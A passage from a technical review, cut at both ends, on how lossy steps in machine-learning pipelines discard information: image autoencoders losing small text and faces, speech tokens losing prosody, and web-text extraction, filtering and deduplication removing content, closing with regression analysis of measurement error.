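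Design and training matter a great deal. Qwen-Image-2.0 has about half the squared error of Step-Video on text, with latents of the same shape and smaller networks. But its squared error on text is about 2.4 times that of its own predecessor, even though the two produce equally many numbers and tie on photographs. The new encoder trades some accuracy on text for a quarter as many positions for the generator to process.

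### Small print and small faces

A PSNR of 32 dB doesn't show whether the words on a receipt are still readable. *TokBench* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether text stayed readable by running pictures through an encoder and decoder and then applying text-recognition software. It used 76,126 pieces of text that the software had read correctly in the originals, and counted a word as preserved only if every letter was right, including capitals. For 17,700 faces, it used a face-recognition network to score the similarity between the original and the reconstruction, with 1 for a perfect match.

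Some of the encoders they tested produce tokens. These encoders replace each latent vector with the nearest entry in a codebook and keep only the entry's number, so that a transformer can generate a picture one token at a time, much as it generates text. The results for the smallest words and faces were:

| Encoder | Words preserved, 256 × 256 | Words preserved, 1024 × 1024 | Face similarity, 256 × 256 |
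|---|---|---|---|
| None (resizing only) | 86.1% | 95.2% | 0.85 |
| VQGAN (tokens) | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.05 |
| UniTok (tokens) | 13.5% | 26.9% | 0.15 |
| SD-XL (4 channels) | 6.9% | 31.4% | 0.18 |
| SD-3.5 (16 channels) | 36.3% | 74.9% | 0.43 |
| FLUX.1-dev (16 channels) | 50.7% | 83.7% | 0.52 |

The resizing row shows the loss from shrinking the picture to the test size alone. At 256 by 256 pixels, shrinking removes about 14 percent of the small words, and the SD-XL encoder then loses most of the rest. PSNR can rank encoders in the wrong order for preserving small words. UniTok scored 21.15 dB and SD-XL 22.52 dB, yet UniTok preserved nearly twice as many.

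Adding training pictures that contain text helped only a little. Wu and colleagues added 230,000 such pictures to the training set of a VQGAN-type encoder that shrinks each side of an image eightfold, and the share of small words it preserved rose from 2.99 to 3.42 percent. With a sixteenfold reduction and none of the added pictures, the share was 0.02 percent. Better encoder design can help more. *InsightTok* (2026) reports an encoder that preserves 28.89 percentage points more text on TokBench than the next-best token encoder with the same compression.

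An encoder whose latents are easy to learn from can still cause a severe loss of this kind. Yue and colleagues trained the same small generator on the latents of several encoders. With VTP, an encoder built for easy learning, the generator averaged 60.06 on three tests of whether pictures match their descriptions, against 52.90 with FLUX.1's encoder. But VTP preserved only 0.14 percent of small words at 256 by 256 pixels. A generator can evidently learn to put the right objects in the right places from latents that preserve almost no readable small words.

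Their own encoder did well on both measures, preserving 69 percent of small words and averaging 63.86. During its training, other networks had to recover both the picture and a vision model's features from latents mixed with noise, which encourages the encoder to store useful detail in a form that survives noise. Without the noise, the average fell to 58.47. The encoder also has 32 channels, twice as many as FLUX.1's, so some of its advantage on text probably comes from storing more numbers. FLUX.2's encoder preserved nearly as many small words, at 67 percent.

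### Does the decoder limit the generator?

Mizutani, Matano and colleagues (2025) say in *oboro*, a report on a Japanese image generator, that the blurry faces and illegible text people often blame on the diffusion model may start in the VAE. They argue that later denoising cannot recover fine detail lost in encoding. For a particular photograph, this follows from the data processing inequality.

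A generator, however, usually makes new pictures and has no original to match. The decoder draws each picture from an array of latents, so the generator can't produce anything the decoder can't draw. But the decoder can add plausible detail that the encoder didn't record, as super-resolution does. This works well for a cat's fur, where the exact position of each hair rarely matters, but less well for small print, where a plausible letter may be the wrong one. Some unusual array of latents might make the decoder draw the right letter, but if the encoder never produced such an array during training, the generator had no chance to learn it.

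In TokBench's tests at 1024 by 1024 pixels, SD-XL's encoder and decoder preserve 96 percent of large words but only 31 percent of small ones. If SD-XL misspells a headline, the diffusion model is probably the cause, but small print may be smeared because the encoder and decoder can't preserve it, however well the diffusion model works.

One response is to build a better encoder and decoder. *VFM-VAE* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing vision model, left unchanged, as the main part of the encoder. The model's final features capture objects well but fine detail poorly, so *VFM-VAE* adds features from earlier layers. It also trains a more elaborate decoder that builds the picture in stages from 8 by 8 to 256 by 256 pixels and is corrected at every size. A diffusion model trained on these latents reached an FID of 2.22 (lower is better) after 80 passes through ImageNet, about ten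 times faster than with earlier encoders. However, FID measures how realistic a set of pictures looks and is a poor measure of whether small print is preserved.

Cai and colleagues keep the latents of a half-size image and add channels for the detail that appears only at full size. A penalty during training gives the added channels a structure similar to the original ones, which slightly worsens reconstruction but makes generation much better. This let them adapt SD-3.5 to generate 1024 by 1024 pixel images from a quarter of the usual number of latent positions, using the equivalent of five days on a single H100.

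Developers can also build image generators without a VAE. The survey *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) covers several that work directly on pixels, including HiDream-O1-Image. Since learning from pixels is slow, Jiang and colleagues first trained a model on latents and then switched it to pixels. Malformed letters persisted when the second stage used only pictures made by the latent model. Adding real photographs and other high-quality images corrected many of them, which is good evidence that the latents lacked useful information.

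The final scores are less clear-cut. On a test of long text passages in images, the pixel version of FLUX.2-klein scored 0.663 and the latent version 0.546. For Z-Image, the pixel version scored 0.925 and the latent version 0.933, so the VAE was apparently not what limited that model. *Rethinking the design space of Vanilla Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that plain pixel models still produce less fine detail than real images contain, and added a small network to sharpen their output. The decoder therefore sets a limit, but a generator can also fall short of real images for other reasons.

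### Residual vector quantization

Speech models often need tokens because a language model chooses its output from a fixed list of symbols. A single codebook is too coarse for good sound unless it is impractically large. Many codecs therefore use residual vector quantization, in which each codebook encodes the error left by the earlier ones.

The method is easiest to follow with a single number, say 37.4. If the first codebook contains the multiples of ten, the closest entry is 40, which leaves −2.6. The second contains small whole numbers, and its closest entry is −3, which leaves 0.4. The third contains tenths and supplies the 0.4. The encoder stores the positions of the three entries, and the decoder adds the entries up: 40 − 3 + 0.4 = 37.4. In a real codec each entry is a long vector, and training determines its values. Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Audio Tokens*,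 a survey, give the general procedure. Starting with the latent vector r₁ = z, the encoder finds the entry cₘ in codebook m that is closest to rₘ, and passes on the remainder:

rₘ₊₁ = rₘ − cₘ

The decoder receives the sum c₁ + c₂ + … + c_M, and the remainder after the last codebook is lost.

Mimi, a speech codec, produces 12.5 frames a second and encodes each frame by choosing one entry from each of 32 codebooks. Each codebook has 2,048 entries, so each choice takes 11 bits and the bit rate is 12.5 × 32 × 11 bits a second, or 4.4 kbps. Uncompressed 16-bit sound at 24 kHz takes 384 kbps, about 87 times as much. The 32 codebooks hold 65,536 vectors in total, but a single codebook would need 2³⁵² entries to offer as many combinations.

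The early codebooks carry most of the information. Many developers randomly vary the number of codebooks during training so the codec still works when a user drops the later ones to save bits. Using eight of Mimi's codebooks would take 1.1 kbps but reproduce the sound less accurately.

### Words without their melody

Researchers train codecs like these to reconstruct the sound, including the voice and any background noise, and call the output acoustic tokens. Semantic tokens come from models such as HuBERT, which learn from unlabeled speech by predicting hidden stretches of it and provide good features for speech recognition. Developers sort these features into, say, 500 clusters and use the cluster numbers as tokens. At 50 tokens a second, this takes only about 450 bits a second, a tenth of Mimi's rate with all its codebooks. Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Speech Codec Probing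 from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* that, despite their name, semantic tokens mainly capture speech sounds, not the meanings of words.

Prosody, the pitch, loudness and timing of speech, is likely to be lost at such a low rate. "You're coming" can be a statement or a question depending on pitch alone. To measure how much semantic tokens respond to prosody, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, raised the pitch of one word by 15 percent, left everything else the same, and counted how many of the word's tokens changed. About 6 percent changed with 100 clusters on HuBERT's tenth layer, and about 9 percent with 2,000 clusters. Making a whole utterance louder had almost no effect on the tokens from HuBERT and two similar models, partly because these models even out the volume internally. Emphasizing a single word had more effect,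 so the tokens retain some of the contrast within a sentence.

The choice of model made a big difference. With emotion2vec, a model trained on emotional speech, 32 percent of the word's tokens changed at the last layer with 100 clusters. Fitting HuBERT's clusters to emotional speech also raised its figure, from 5.9 to 7.1 percent. Semantic tokens don't fully remove information about the speaker either. When different people read the same sentence, about 41 percent of HuBERT's tokens differed with 100 clusters, so the tokens may well carry traces of sex, age and accent.

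*Character-Level Prosody Control for Mandarin Speech Synthesis* (2026) compares tokens from speech-recognition training with tokens from reconstruction codecs by altering the pitch and loudness of 1,000 recordings. The tokens of CosyVoice2, the recognition-based system, changed least, while the strongest alterations changed nearly the entire token sequence of TaDiCodec, a reconstruction codec. But CosyVoice2's tokens also changed least when faint noise was added, so they may be more stable in general. With only one recognition-based system in the comparison, the paper calls the result "hypothesis-generating". Even when altering the pitch changes the tokens, a model can't necessarily work out the pitch from them.

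Training an encoder for speech recognition doesn't seem to remove prosody by itself. Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke (2026), in *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know*, tried to detect when a speaker had finished talking. Adding measurements of pitch, speaking rate and pauses helped a lot with raw audio, but hardly at all with the output of even the first layer of a speech recognition encoder. The encoder's continuous features already contained most of that information. Much of the loss therefore probably happens when developers reduce these features to a few hundred clusters. This fits the finding that using more clusters usually makes the tokens more sensitive to pitch.

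Some newer encoders are trained for both purposes at once. *Phonological Tokenizer* (2026) adds a weighted reconstruction error to the recognition error, so the tokens have to support both a transcript and a copy of the sound. *Universal Speech Token Learning via Low-Bitrate Neural Codec and Pretrained Representations* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses separate tokens for the speaker's lasting traits, the words, and what remains, chiefly prosody. Its training objective is a variant of distortion plus λ times bit rate, with the bit rate replaced by its distance from a target. This objective doesn't reward the codec for using fewer bits than the target, so the codec can use those bits for intonation that it might otherwise have dropped.

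## What is lost when web pages become training text?

The steps that turn web pages into training text mostly delete parts of pages or whole pages, whereas neural encoders make every picture or recording coarser. Developers design each step to remove something the model doesn't need, such as menus, spam or repeated copies of a press release, but each step can also remove information that appears nowhere else in the data.

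Very little of a web archive survives conversion to training text. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) processed 26 crawls of German university websites, containing 1.88 billion stored copies of web pages. Extraction failed or produced no more than 300 characters for 58 percent of the copies. Only 111 million of the remaining 786 million texts were distinct, so about 6 percent of the original number was left before any quality filtering.

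### Extraction

Most open collections of web text start from Common Crawl, a public archive that offers each page both as HTML, the code from which a browser draws the page, and as plain text. The plain text contains many menus and other text from outside the page's main content. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that models trained on text taken from the HTML with a better extractor scored at least 2.5 points higher on a set of general tests than models trained on the archive's plain text.

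An extractor has to separate the main content from menus, advertisements and cookie notices, but the HTML often doesn't mark which is which, so most extractors rely on clues. The extractor jusText splits the page into blocks and classifies each by its length, share of links and number of stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of"). Trafilatura uses a larger set of rules and also tries to capture lists, tables and comments. Resiliparse applies simple rules to the HTML tags and runs about eight times as fast as trafilatura.

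These clues work well on articles. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026) scored extractors by how well their output matched the words of the main content, with 1 for a perfect match. Six leading tools scored 0.87 to 0.93 on articles, but 0.52 to 0.79 on forums and 0.46 to 0.67 on product pages. Foley built the tool with the best overall score, but the others also scored lower on forums and product pages. Many extractors remove comments as clutter, which on a forum removes the discussion itself. Online shops often keep product descriptions in a block of data outside the visible page that most extractors don't read.

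An extractor can also find the right part of a page and still damage it. A fan website's page about a Pokémon character includes a table of its moves, two rows of which are:

| Level | Move | Type | Cat. | Pwr. | Acc. | PP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Water Gun | Water | Special | 40 | 100% | 25 |
| 45 | Earthquake | Ground | Physical | 100 | 100% | 10 |

Resiliparse turns these rows into:

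```
1010 Water Gun Water Special 04040 100100% 25
4545 Earthquake Ground Physical 100100 100100% 10
```

The extracted text runs several numbers together, probably because the page contains hidden copies of them for sorting. A reader could work out that 04040 means 40 only by noticing the pattern. Trafilatura loses many of the table cells on this page, and jusText removes the tables altogether.

Code depends even more on layout. This is a shortened Python example from a blog post:

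```
def handler(request):
    request.start_session()
    for key, value in request.cookies():
        print "COOKIE:", key, value
```

Trafilatura puts it all on one line:

```
def handler(request): request.start_session() for key, value in request.cookies(): print "COOKIE:", key, value
```

Python uses indentation to show which statements belong to a loop, so the second version, which has lost its indentation, no longer runs. If another statement followed the last one, a reader couldn't tell from the text whether it belonged inside the loop. Resiliparse keeps the layout. jusText deletes the code but keeps the sentence after it, which begins "The above code will work".

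### Three extractors and one filter

*Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) ran all three tools on the same Common Crawl pages, then put each version through the filters and duplicate removal used for DCLM-Baseline, an English data set. Of the pages that survived in at least one version, 61 percent survived in only one. The filters score the extracted text, so a leftover menu or a missing paragraph can determine whether the whole page is kept.

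Some of the 61 percent is due to chance, because duplicate removal may keep different copies of the same text in different versions. Chance doesn't seem to be the main cause, because when Li and colleagues combined the three versions and removed duplicates again, the number of tokens fell by only 7 to 8 percent.

Resiliparse alone yielded 386 billion tokens. Combining its output with that of trafilatura and jusText yielded 565 billion, 46 percent more, with the same filter settings. Also relaxing the quality filter for trafilatura and jusText, to keep the top 15 percent of pages instead of the top 11 percent, raised the total to 662 billion tokens, 71 percent more than Resiliparse alone. After the second round of duplicate removal, the gain was up to 58 percent.

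The larger collection produced about equally good models. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 47.6 on CORE_V2, an average of 22 general tests, compared with 47.4 for resiliparse alone. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the score fell from 52.9 to 50.8. Loosening the filter on resiliparse's text until it yielded 650 billion tokens lowered the MMLU score more, to 47.4. The additional pages helped most when data was scarce. In an experiment with only a quarter of the usual pages, training a smaller model took 15 passes through resiliparse's text, and the model scored 30.8 on CORE_V2. With the largest combined collection, training took fewer than nine passes and the model scored 33.5.

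Li and colleagues tested tables and code separately. They collected pages with genuine data tables and made them a fifth of the training data for one set of 7B models. For another set, pages with code blocks made up a quarter of the data in the final stage of training. The table below also includes general scores for 7B models trained without these collections.

| Extractor | General tests (CORE_V2) | Questions about tables (WikiTableQuestions) | Writing code (HumanEval) |
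|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | 42.6 | 11.9 | 25.0 |
| trafilatura | 41.9 | 3.7 | 24.0 |
| jusText | 41.2 | 1.6 | 21.4 |
| No added table or code pages | – | 1.1 | 22.5 |

jusText did badly on tables because it generally deletes them. Resiliparse's lead over trafilatura is more surprising, because trafilatura tries to mark the columns and resiliparse only puts spaces between them. Resiliparse's model did better even when the test tables used column marks like trafilatura's. Trafilatura's missing cells may be the reason, but Li and colleagues couldn't rule out other differences in the extracted text.

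On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the gap between resiliparse and jusText was 3.6 points. The code pages extracted by jusText were less useful than ordinary web pages would have been. Trafilatura's damage to line breaks mattered much less, and its model scored 28.0 in Python, slightly above the 26.7 of resiliparse's model. All these models had also trained on a large collection of properly formatted source code, and they probably learned from it the layout that the web pages had lost. In models trained from scratch, code pages didn't raise the average score with any extractor.

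These differences barely showed on general benchmarks, partly because those benchmarks mostly test language and general knowledge. A model can learn both from articles, the pages on which extractors agree best. The models in each comparison also trained on the same number of tokens, so other pages replaced any that an extractor had lost. The remaining differences in score were too small to distinguish from chance. Over three training runs of a 1B model, resiliparse averaged 28.3 and trafilatura 28.6, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0.

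### A language model as the extractor

*AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the hand-written rules with MinerU-HTML, an extractor built around a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The program first removes styling and scripts and cuts the page into blocks, keeping most tables and lists whole. It shortens long blocks, since the first 200 characters of a paragraph are usually enough to classify it. The model then labels each block "main" or "other". It can't invent text because it can output only these labels. The program copies the full "main" blocks from the original page and converts them to Markdown, a simple text format that marks headings, tables and code with ordinary characters. Tables too complex for Markdown stay in HTML.

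Running even a small model on every page of Common Crawl would cost too much, so Ma and colleagues group pages that share a template, run the model on one page from each group, and turn its output into rules for the rest. They estimate that the model has to process only 0.4 percent of the archive's 300 billion pages.

They compared the results with human-made extractions of 545 pages rich in code, formulas and tables:

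| Extractor | Code | Formulas | Table structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU-HTML | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| trafilatura | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| resiliparse | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

Resiliparse scores close to zero on tables here, although the model trained on its text was by far the best at tables in Li and colleagues' experiment. The structure score compares how rows and cells are nested, so a table written as plain text scores low even if every number is there. A language model can evidently still learn a lot from such text. MinerU-HTML preserves more structure, but a high structure score is weak evidence that a model trained on the extracted text will answer questions about tables better.

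To test the effect on training, Ma and colleagues extracted text from the same two Common Crawl snapshots with MinerU-HTML and with trafilatura, applied identical filters, and trained a 1.5B-parameter model on 62 billion tokens from each extraction. The average score on 13 benchmarks was 50.82 percent with MinerU-HTML and 49.74 percent with trafilatura. Most of the gain came from tests of general knowledge. The 1.08-point difference is not much larger than the variation between runs that Li and colleagues measured in a model of similar size, but the MinerU-HTML model was ahead at 14 of 15 checkpoints during training. None of the benchmarks tests tables or code, so the experiment doesn't show whether preserving tables and code made the model better at handling them.

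### Language and quality filters

Developers use language identification to remove pages in languages they don't want. For the English data set FineWeb, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, kept the roughly 40 percent of pages that a small classifier gave an English score of at least 0.65. Such classifiers can also remove English pages by mistake. Code can lower a page's English score, so Li and colleagues reduced their threshold to 0.25 for pages with code blocks.

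The same score from a language classifier can mean different things in different languages. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 1,000 languages, found that thresholds above 0.8 worked best for Arabic and Russian. The best threshold for Swahili was about 0.3, and even that removed almost 65 percent of the pages labeled as Swahili. The team set each threshold one standard deviation below the language's median score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. If the classifier has no label for a language, pages in that language are dropped or labeled as another language. This is one of several ways filters exclude some people's writing more than others'.

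Quality filters use rules or a classifier to remove spam, gibberish and pages with little real text. C4, the older collection of cleaned web pages, keeps only lines that end in punctuation and drops any page that contains a curly bracket. The bracket rule removes stray program code, but also tutorials for the many programming languages that use brackets. The punctuation rule removes menu items, along with most headings, table rows and lines of poetry. Penedo and colleagues found that it deleted about 30 percent of FineWeb's tokens, while all of C4's other rules deleted about 7 percent. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, the other rules together improved scores more than the punctuation rule.

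A classifier can be far stricter. FineWeb-Edu keeps only the 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens that a classifier rated most educational, and models trained on it do much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. But these tests resemble the text the classifier favors, so they are poor evidence of what a model loses when product reviews, gossip and small talk disappear from its training data. Idahl and colleagues label every document by type, quality, audience and other properties but leave it in the collection, so other developers can choose what to remove.

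### Duplicates

To remove exact duplicates, a program computes a short fingerprint of each text and keeps one text per fingerprint, which removes only repetition. Idahl and colleagues make this process lossless by also recording how often, when and at which addresses each text appeared, so anyone could restore the original proportions.

Removing near-duplicates is not. The usual method, MinHash, compares documents by their overlapping sequences of, for example, five words. In FineWeb's version, a program computes 112 hashes for each document, in 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight hashes match in at least one group. Let s be the number of sequences that the two documents share, divided by the number that occur in either. Each hash matches with probability s, so the chance that the program treats the documents as duplicates is

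1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

Two documents that share half of their sequences have about a 5 percent chance of being counted as duplicates, and two that share three quarters have a 77 percent chance. Any difference between them, such as a corrected figure in a later version, may be lost when they are counted as one. *CCNet* (2019) describes a pipeline that replaces all numbers with a placeholder before it compares paragraphs. "The ferry leaves at 9" and "The ferry leaves at 5" then count as the same paragraph, and the pipeline keeps only one of them.

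Developers accept such losses because repetition can waste much of the computation used in training. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) filled 10 percent of the training data with repeated documents. In the worst case, when each of these documents was repeated somewhat more than 100 times, a model with 344 million parameters did only as well as one trained without repetition using 67 percent as much computation. Repeating many documents a few times, or a few documents thousands of times, generally did less harm. Chudnovsky and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity loses some accuracy on new text by fitting the repeated text.

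Removing every duplicate, however, also changes the proportions of what remains. Suppose a good reference page appears in 100 crawls, while 100 junk pages appear in one crawl each. The reference page makes up half of the collection before duplicates are removed and about 1 percent afterwards. Something similar happened when Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates from all of FineWeb's crawls together, starting with the newest. In a crawl from 2013, this left about 10 percent of the text, and a model trained on it did worse than one trained on the text they had removed. The remaining text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. Removing duplicates only within each crawl left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion and produced better models.

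Other experiments suggest that keeping exactly one copy isn't always best. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports that removing more duplicates lowered the average score on general tests from 55.0 to 53.3 when the model went through the data once, but raised it slightly, from 49.0 to 49.5, with ten passes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed near-duplicate documents from FineWeb-Edu, which cut it from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion and changed the average score only from 51.89 to 51.51 (*Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*).

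Wang and colleagues then looked for repeated passages inside the remaining documents. Passages with many copies were mostly menus, license notices and advertisements, while those with few copies included ordinary paragraphs and quotations. They therefore chose how many copies to keep based on a passage's frequency and length. If a very short passage appears three times, their formula keeps all three copies. If it appears 33 times, the formula keeps about 12, and if it appears 200 times, only one. The formula keeps one copy of any passage of 512 characters or more, although the program leaves isolated short repeats in place. This method gave an average score of 52.90, compared with 52.14 for keeping one copy of everything.

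The number of copies of a document can also indicate its quality. Penedo and colleagues found that, among French web pages, FineWeb2's quality filters removed documents at the highest rates when they had either no copies or the most copies. They used this pattern to decide how often to repeat each document, up to ten times, and the resulting models generally improved. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese, also gives more weight to documents with more copies, but caps the weight of very large groups of copies, which tend to be spam. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing all exact copies first and later repeating documents that score well for quality. *SoftDedup* (2024) keeps common text but gives it less weight.

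Repetition can also carry information about how common something is. A language model learns how likely one piece of text is to follow another, partly from repeated copies. Suppose 900 software projects include the full text of one license and 100 include another. After duplicate removal, each license text appears once, and the model can't learn from them that one is nine times as common. It may still learn this from articles about licenses, because duplicate removal leaves differently worded mentions in place. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models recall facts more reliably when they occur more often in the training text, so removing repeated mentions could plausibly weaken some of that knowledge. However, the number of copies on the web is a biased measure of how common something is in the world, since a single shop can put the same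 footer on a million pages.

### Tokens

Splitting the remaining text into tokens normally loses nothing. Most current language models use a fixed vocabulary of character sequences, with single bytes as a fallback for anything else, and joining the tokens restores the original text. But the model receives a number for each token instead of its letters, which can make spelling harder to learn.

The loss comes from changes that some tokenizers make to the text before converting it into tokens. Older models often converted all text to lower case, so "Polish" and "polish" became the same word. Some tokenizers reduce several spaces to one, which destroys the indentation of code, and some replace unfamiliar characters with a single "unknown" symbol. Others convert special characters to simpler ones, which can turn 10² into 102.

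## How does lost information change a fitted model?

The effect of lost information is easiest to calculate for a straight line fitted to pairs of numbers. Let x be a measurement with mean 0 and variance 1, and let y = 2x + ε, where ε is noise with variance 1 that is unrelated to x. A codec replaces each x with a reconstruction, x̃, with an average squared error of 0.25. If x is Gaussian, that is the smallest error any codec could achieve at one bit per value.

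Least squares, the usual way to fit a line, gives the slope

b = cov(x̃, y) / var(x̃).

The covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. On the original data, the covariance is 2 and the variance is 1, so the slope is 2. On compressed data, the slope depends on both the kind and the size of the error.

### Noise added to x

Suppose the codec adds an error u that is independent of x and ε and has variance 0.25, so that x̃ = x + u. The error has nothing to do with y, so the covariance stays at 2. The variance of the stored values rises to 1 + 0.25, and the slope falls:

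b = 2 / 1.25 = 1.6.

Statisticians call this classical measurement error. Jerzak and Jessee (2025) show in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* that the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by var(x) / (var(x) + var(u)), which is 0.8 here. An unusually high stored value tends to be high partly because its error was positive, so the matching y is usually lower than the true line predicts. Collecting more data doesn't remove the bias, because the estimate converges to 1.6.

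Whether the slope of 1.6 is a mistake depends on how the model is used. It is the best slope for predicting y from equally noisy values of x, where it adds 0.8 to the unexplained variance and the true slope of 2 would add 1. But if the model later receives clean values of x, a slope of 1.6 adds an avoidable squared error of 0.4² = 0.16. It also understates how much y really changes with x.

### Averages of values that share a code

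Now suppose that the encoder gives similar values the same code and the decoder returns their average, x̂. If 0.4 and 1.2 share a code, both become 0.8. Within each code the errors average to zero, so the error u = x − x̂ is uncorrelated with x̂, and the variances add up in the other direction: var(x) = var(x̂) + var(u), or 1 = 0.75 + 0.25. The stored values now vary less than the originals. Their covariance with y is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, and the slope is

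b = 1.5 / 0.75 = 2.

The slope stays at 2 because the average y of the items that share a code is still twice their average x. But the points scatter more widely around the line. Substituting x = x̂ + u gives y = 2x̂ + 2u + ε, and the new term 2u has variance 4 × 0.25 = 1, which raises the unexplained variance from 1 to 2.

This is Berkson error, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1950. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* describes how it arises in epidemiology when researchers assign every member of a group the group's average exposure. Any quantizer with the smallest possible squared error has the same property, according to *Functional quantization-based stratified sampling methods* (2010). Berkson error still makes the slope less certain. The slope's sampling variance is the unexplained variance divided by n × var(x̂). It rises from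 1/n to 2/(0.75n), so the fit needs about 2.7 times as many examples to estimate the slope equally precisely.

Practical codecs often round to multiples of a step instead of returning averages, which can change the fitted slope. If x follows a bell curve and the codec rounds it to the nearest multiple of 1.73, the squared error is 0.25, the variance of the stored values is 1.24 and the slope is 1.60, almost exactly as with independent noise. If the decoder instead uses the same bits on disk to return the average of the values that round to each multiple (1.38 in place of 1.73, for example), the slope goes back to 2 and the squared error falls to 0.20.

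Rounding error isn't exactly like noise. *On Constrained Randomized Quantization* (2012) points out that a quantizer without randomness can't produce an error independent of its source. To fit a straight line, though, the error only needs to be nearly uncorrelated with x. *Sample variance of rounded variables* (2021) gives the standard deviation of the rounding error as about 0.289 of a step, or 0.5 for a step of 1.73.

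Many training pipelines rescale each input to a variance of 1, which removes most of the difference between the two slopes. The slope becomes 2/√1.25 = 1.79 with added noise and 2 × √0.75 = 1.73 with averages. An unchanged slope is therefore weak evidence that a codec has kept the useful information, and the rise in unexplained variance is a better measure.

### Compressing what the model must predict

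The two kinds of error swap roles when the codec compresses y instead of x. Adding independent noise to y leaves the slope at 2 and only increases the scatter. Averaging lowers it. Let v be the variance of y, and suppose that the codec again loses a quarter of it, so that var(ŷ) = 0.75v. If x and y are jointly Gaussian, the best estimate of x from y is (2/v)y. The code depends only on y, so

cov(x, ŷ) = (2/v) × cov(y, ŷ) = (2/v) × 0.75v = 1.5.

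Since x still has variance 1, the slope is 1.5. If x and y aren't jointly Gaussian, the slope depends on where the boundaries between codes fall.

A classifier trained on JPEGs has compressed inputs and intact labels. A text-to-image generator instead has the caption as its input and the compressed picture as its target. The straight-line fit suggests that such a generator could learn to respond too weakly to the caption, at least for the detail that the encoder averages away. Image generators are far from linear, so this is only a plausible risk.

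### Several features at once

The reassuring result for averages depends on x being the only input. Suppose the model also receives a feature c that has a correlation of 0.8 with x but no effect of its own on y. With the original x, the fitted coefficients are 2 for x and 0 for c. After compression, c contains information about the part of x that the codec lost, and the fit uses it:

| Version of x | Coefficient of x | Coefficient of c |
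|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0 |
| With independent noise | 1.18 | 0.66 |
| Averages from an ideal Gaussian code | 1.38 | 0.77 |

The noise row follows from Jerzak and Jessee's rule for several predictors, which replaces var(x) with the part that c can't explain, 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the factor is 0.36/0.61 = 0.59. The averages no longer keep the slope unbiased because the Berkson result requires the error to be uncorrelated with the model's other inputs, as Boe, Shaw and colleagues (2022) explain in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses*.

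Using c is sensible as long as its relation to x holds. But if c is the background of a photograph and x is a faint feature of the object in front of it, the model will make worse predictions when the object appears against a new background. Compression can therefore push a model toward a shortcut without visibly changing the picture. With more inputs, the coefficients can shift in either direction, and *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* adds that classical error makes curved relations look straighter.

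### Tails, rare features and faint ones

Lossy compression affects a generator that learns the distribution of x, even when it leaves the slope unchanged. The generator learns a variance of 0.75 from averages and 1.25 from noisy copies. If the stored values are still normally distributed, 2.1 percent of the averages lie more than two original standard deviations from the mean, compared with 4.6 percent of the originals and 7.4 percent of the noisy copies. Averaging reduces the share beyond three original standard deviations to about a fifth of what it was.

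A codec that minimizes squared error also gains little by keeping a rare feature. Let z be 1 in one item out of 100 and 0 in the rest. Its variance is 0.0099, so erasing it adds only about 0.01 to the codec's squared error. If z raises y by 10, erasing it adds 0.99 to the unexplained variance, about as much as losing a quarter of x. Nearly all of that error is on the rare items, where the model's predictions are now 9.9 too low. More data would not reveal the effect, because the stored z is always 0. The same arithmetic applies when one codebook is used for groups of very different sizes.

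A faint feature can survive rounding to a step much larger than itself, but only if the values also vary for other reasons. Suppose a texture raises a coefficient by a tenth of a step. If the coefficient also varies from block to block with a standard deviation of half a step, the texture slightly changes how often it rounds up, and the average over many blocks preserves about 99 percent of the shift. If the other variation is only a tenth of a step, about 3 values in 100,000 round to anything but zero, and the texture is practically gone. Rounding is therefore most likely to erase a faint signal completely in smooth, clean areas.

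### When loss is harmless, and when it helps

A reduced version of the data is sufficient for predicting Y if the discarded part would add no information about Y to what remains. If X is the original data and T is what the codec keeps, this means that the data processing inequality for mutual information, I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), holds with equality.

If two neighboring pixels, a and b, vary independently with variance 1, then x = (a + b)/√2 and z = (a − b)/√2 are also independent with variance 1. A codec that stores only x discards half of the total variance. For the task y = 2x + ε, the fitted line and its scatter stay the same. For a second task, w = 2z + ε, the codec's output has no relation to w, and the unexplained variance rises by 4, which is all the variance z could have explained. A codec that stored only z would have the same squared error but the opposite effect on the two tasks. A test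 on one label is therefore poor evidence that compressed data is safe for another.

With limited training data, discarding the right things can even improve a model. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove this for two classes of items scattered around the means μ and −μ in d dimensions, with noise of variance σ² in each. The classifier estimates each class's mean from N examples and assigns a new item to the nearer one. In high dimensions its error rate is approximately

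Q(√S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²))),

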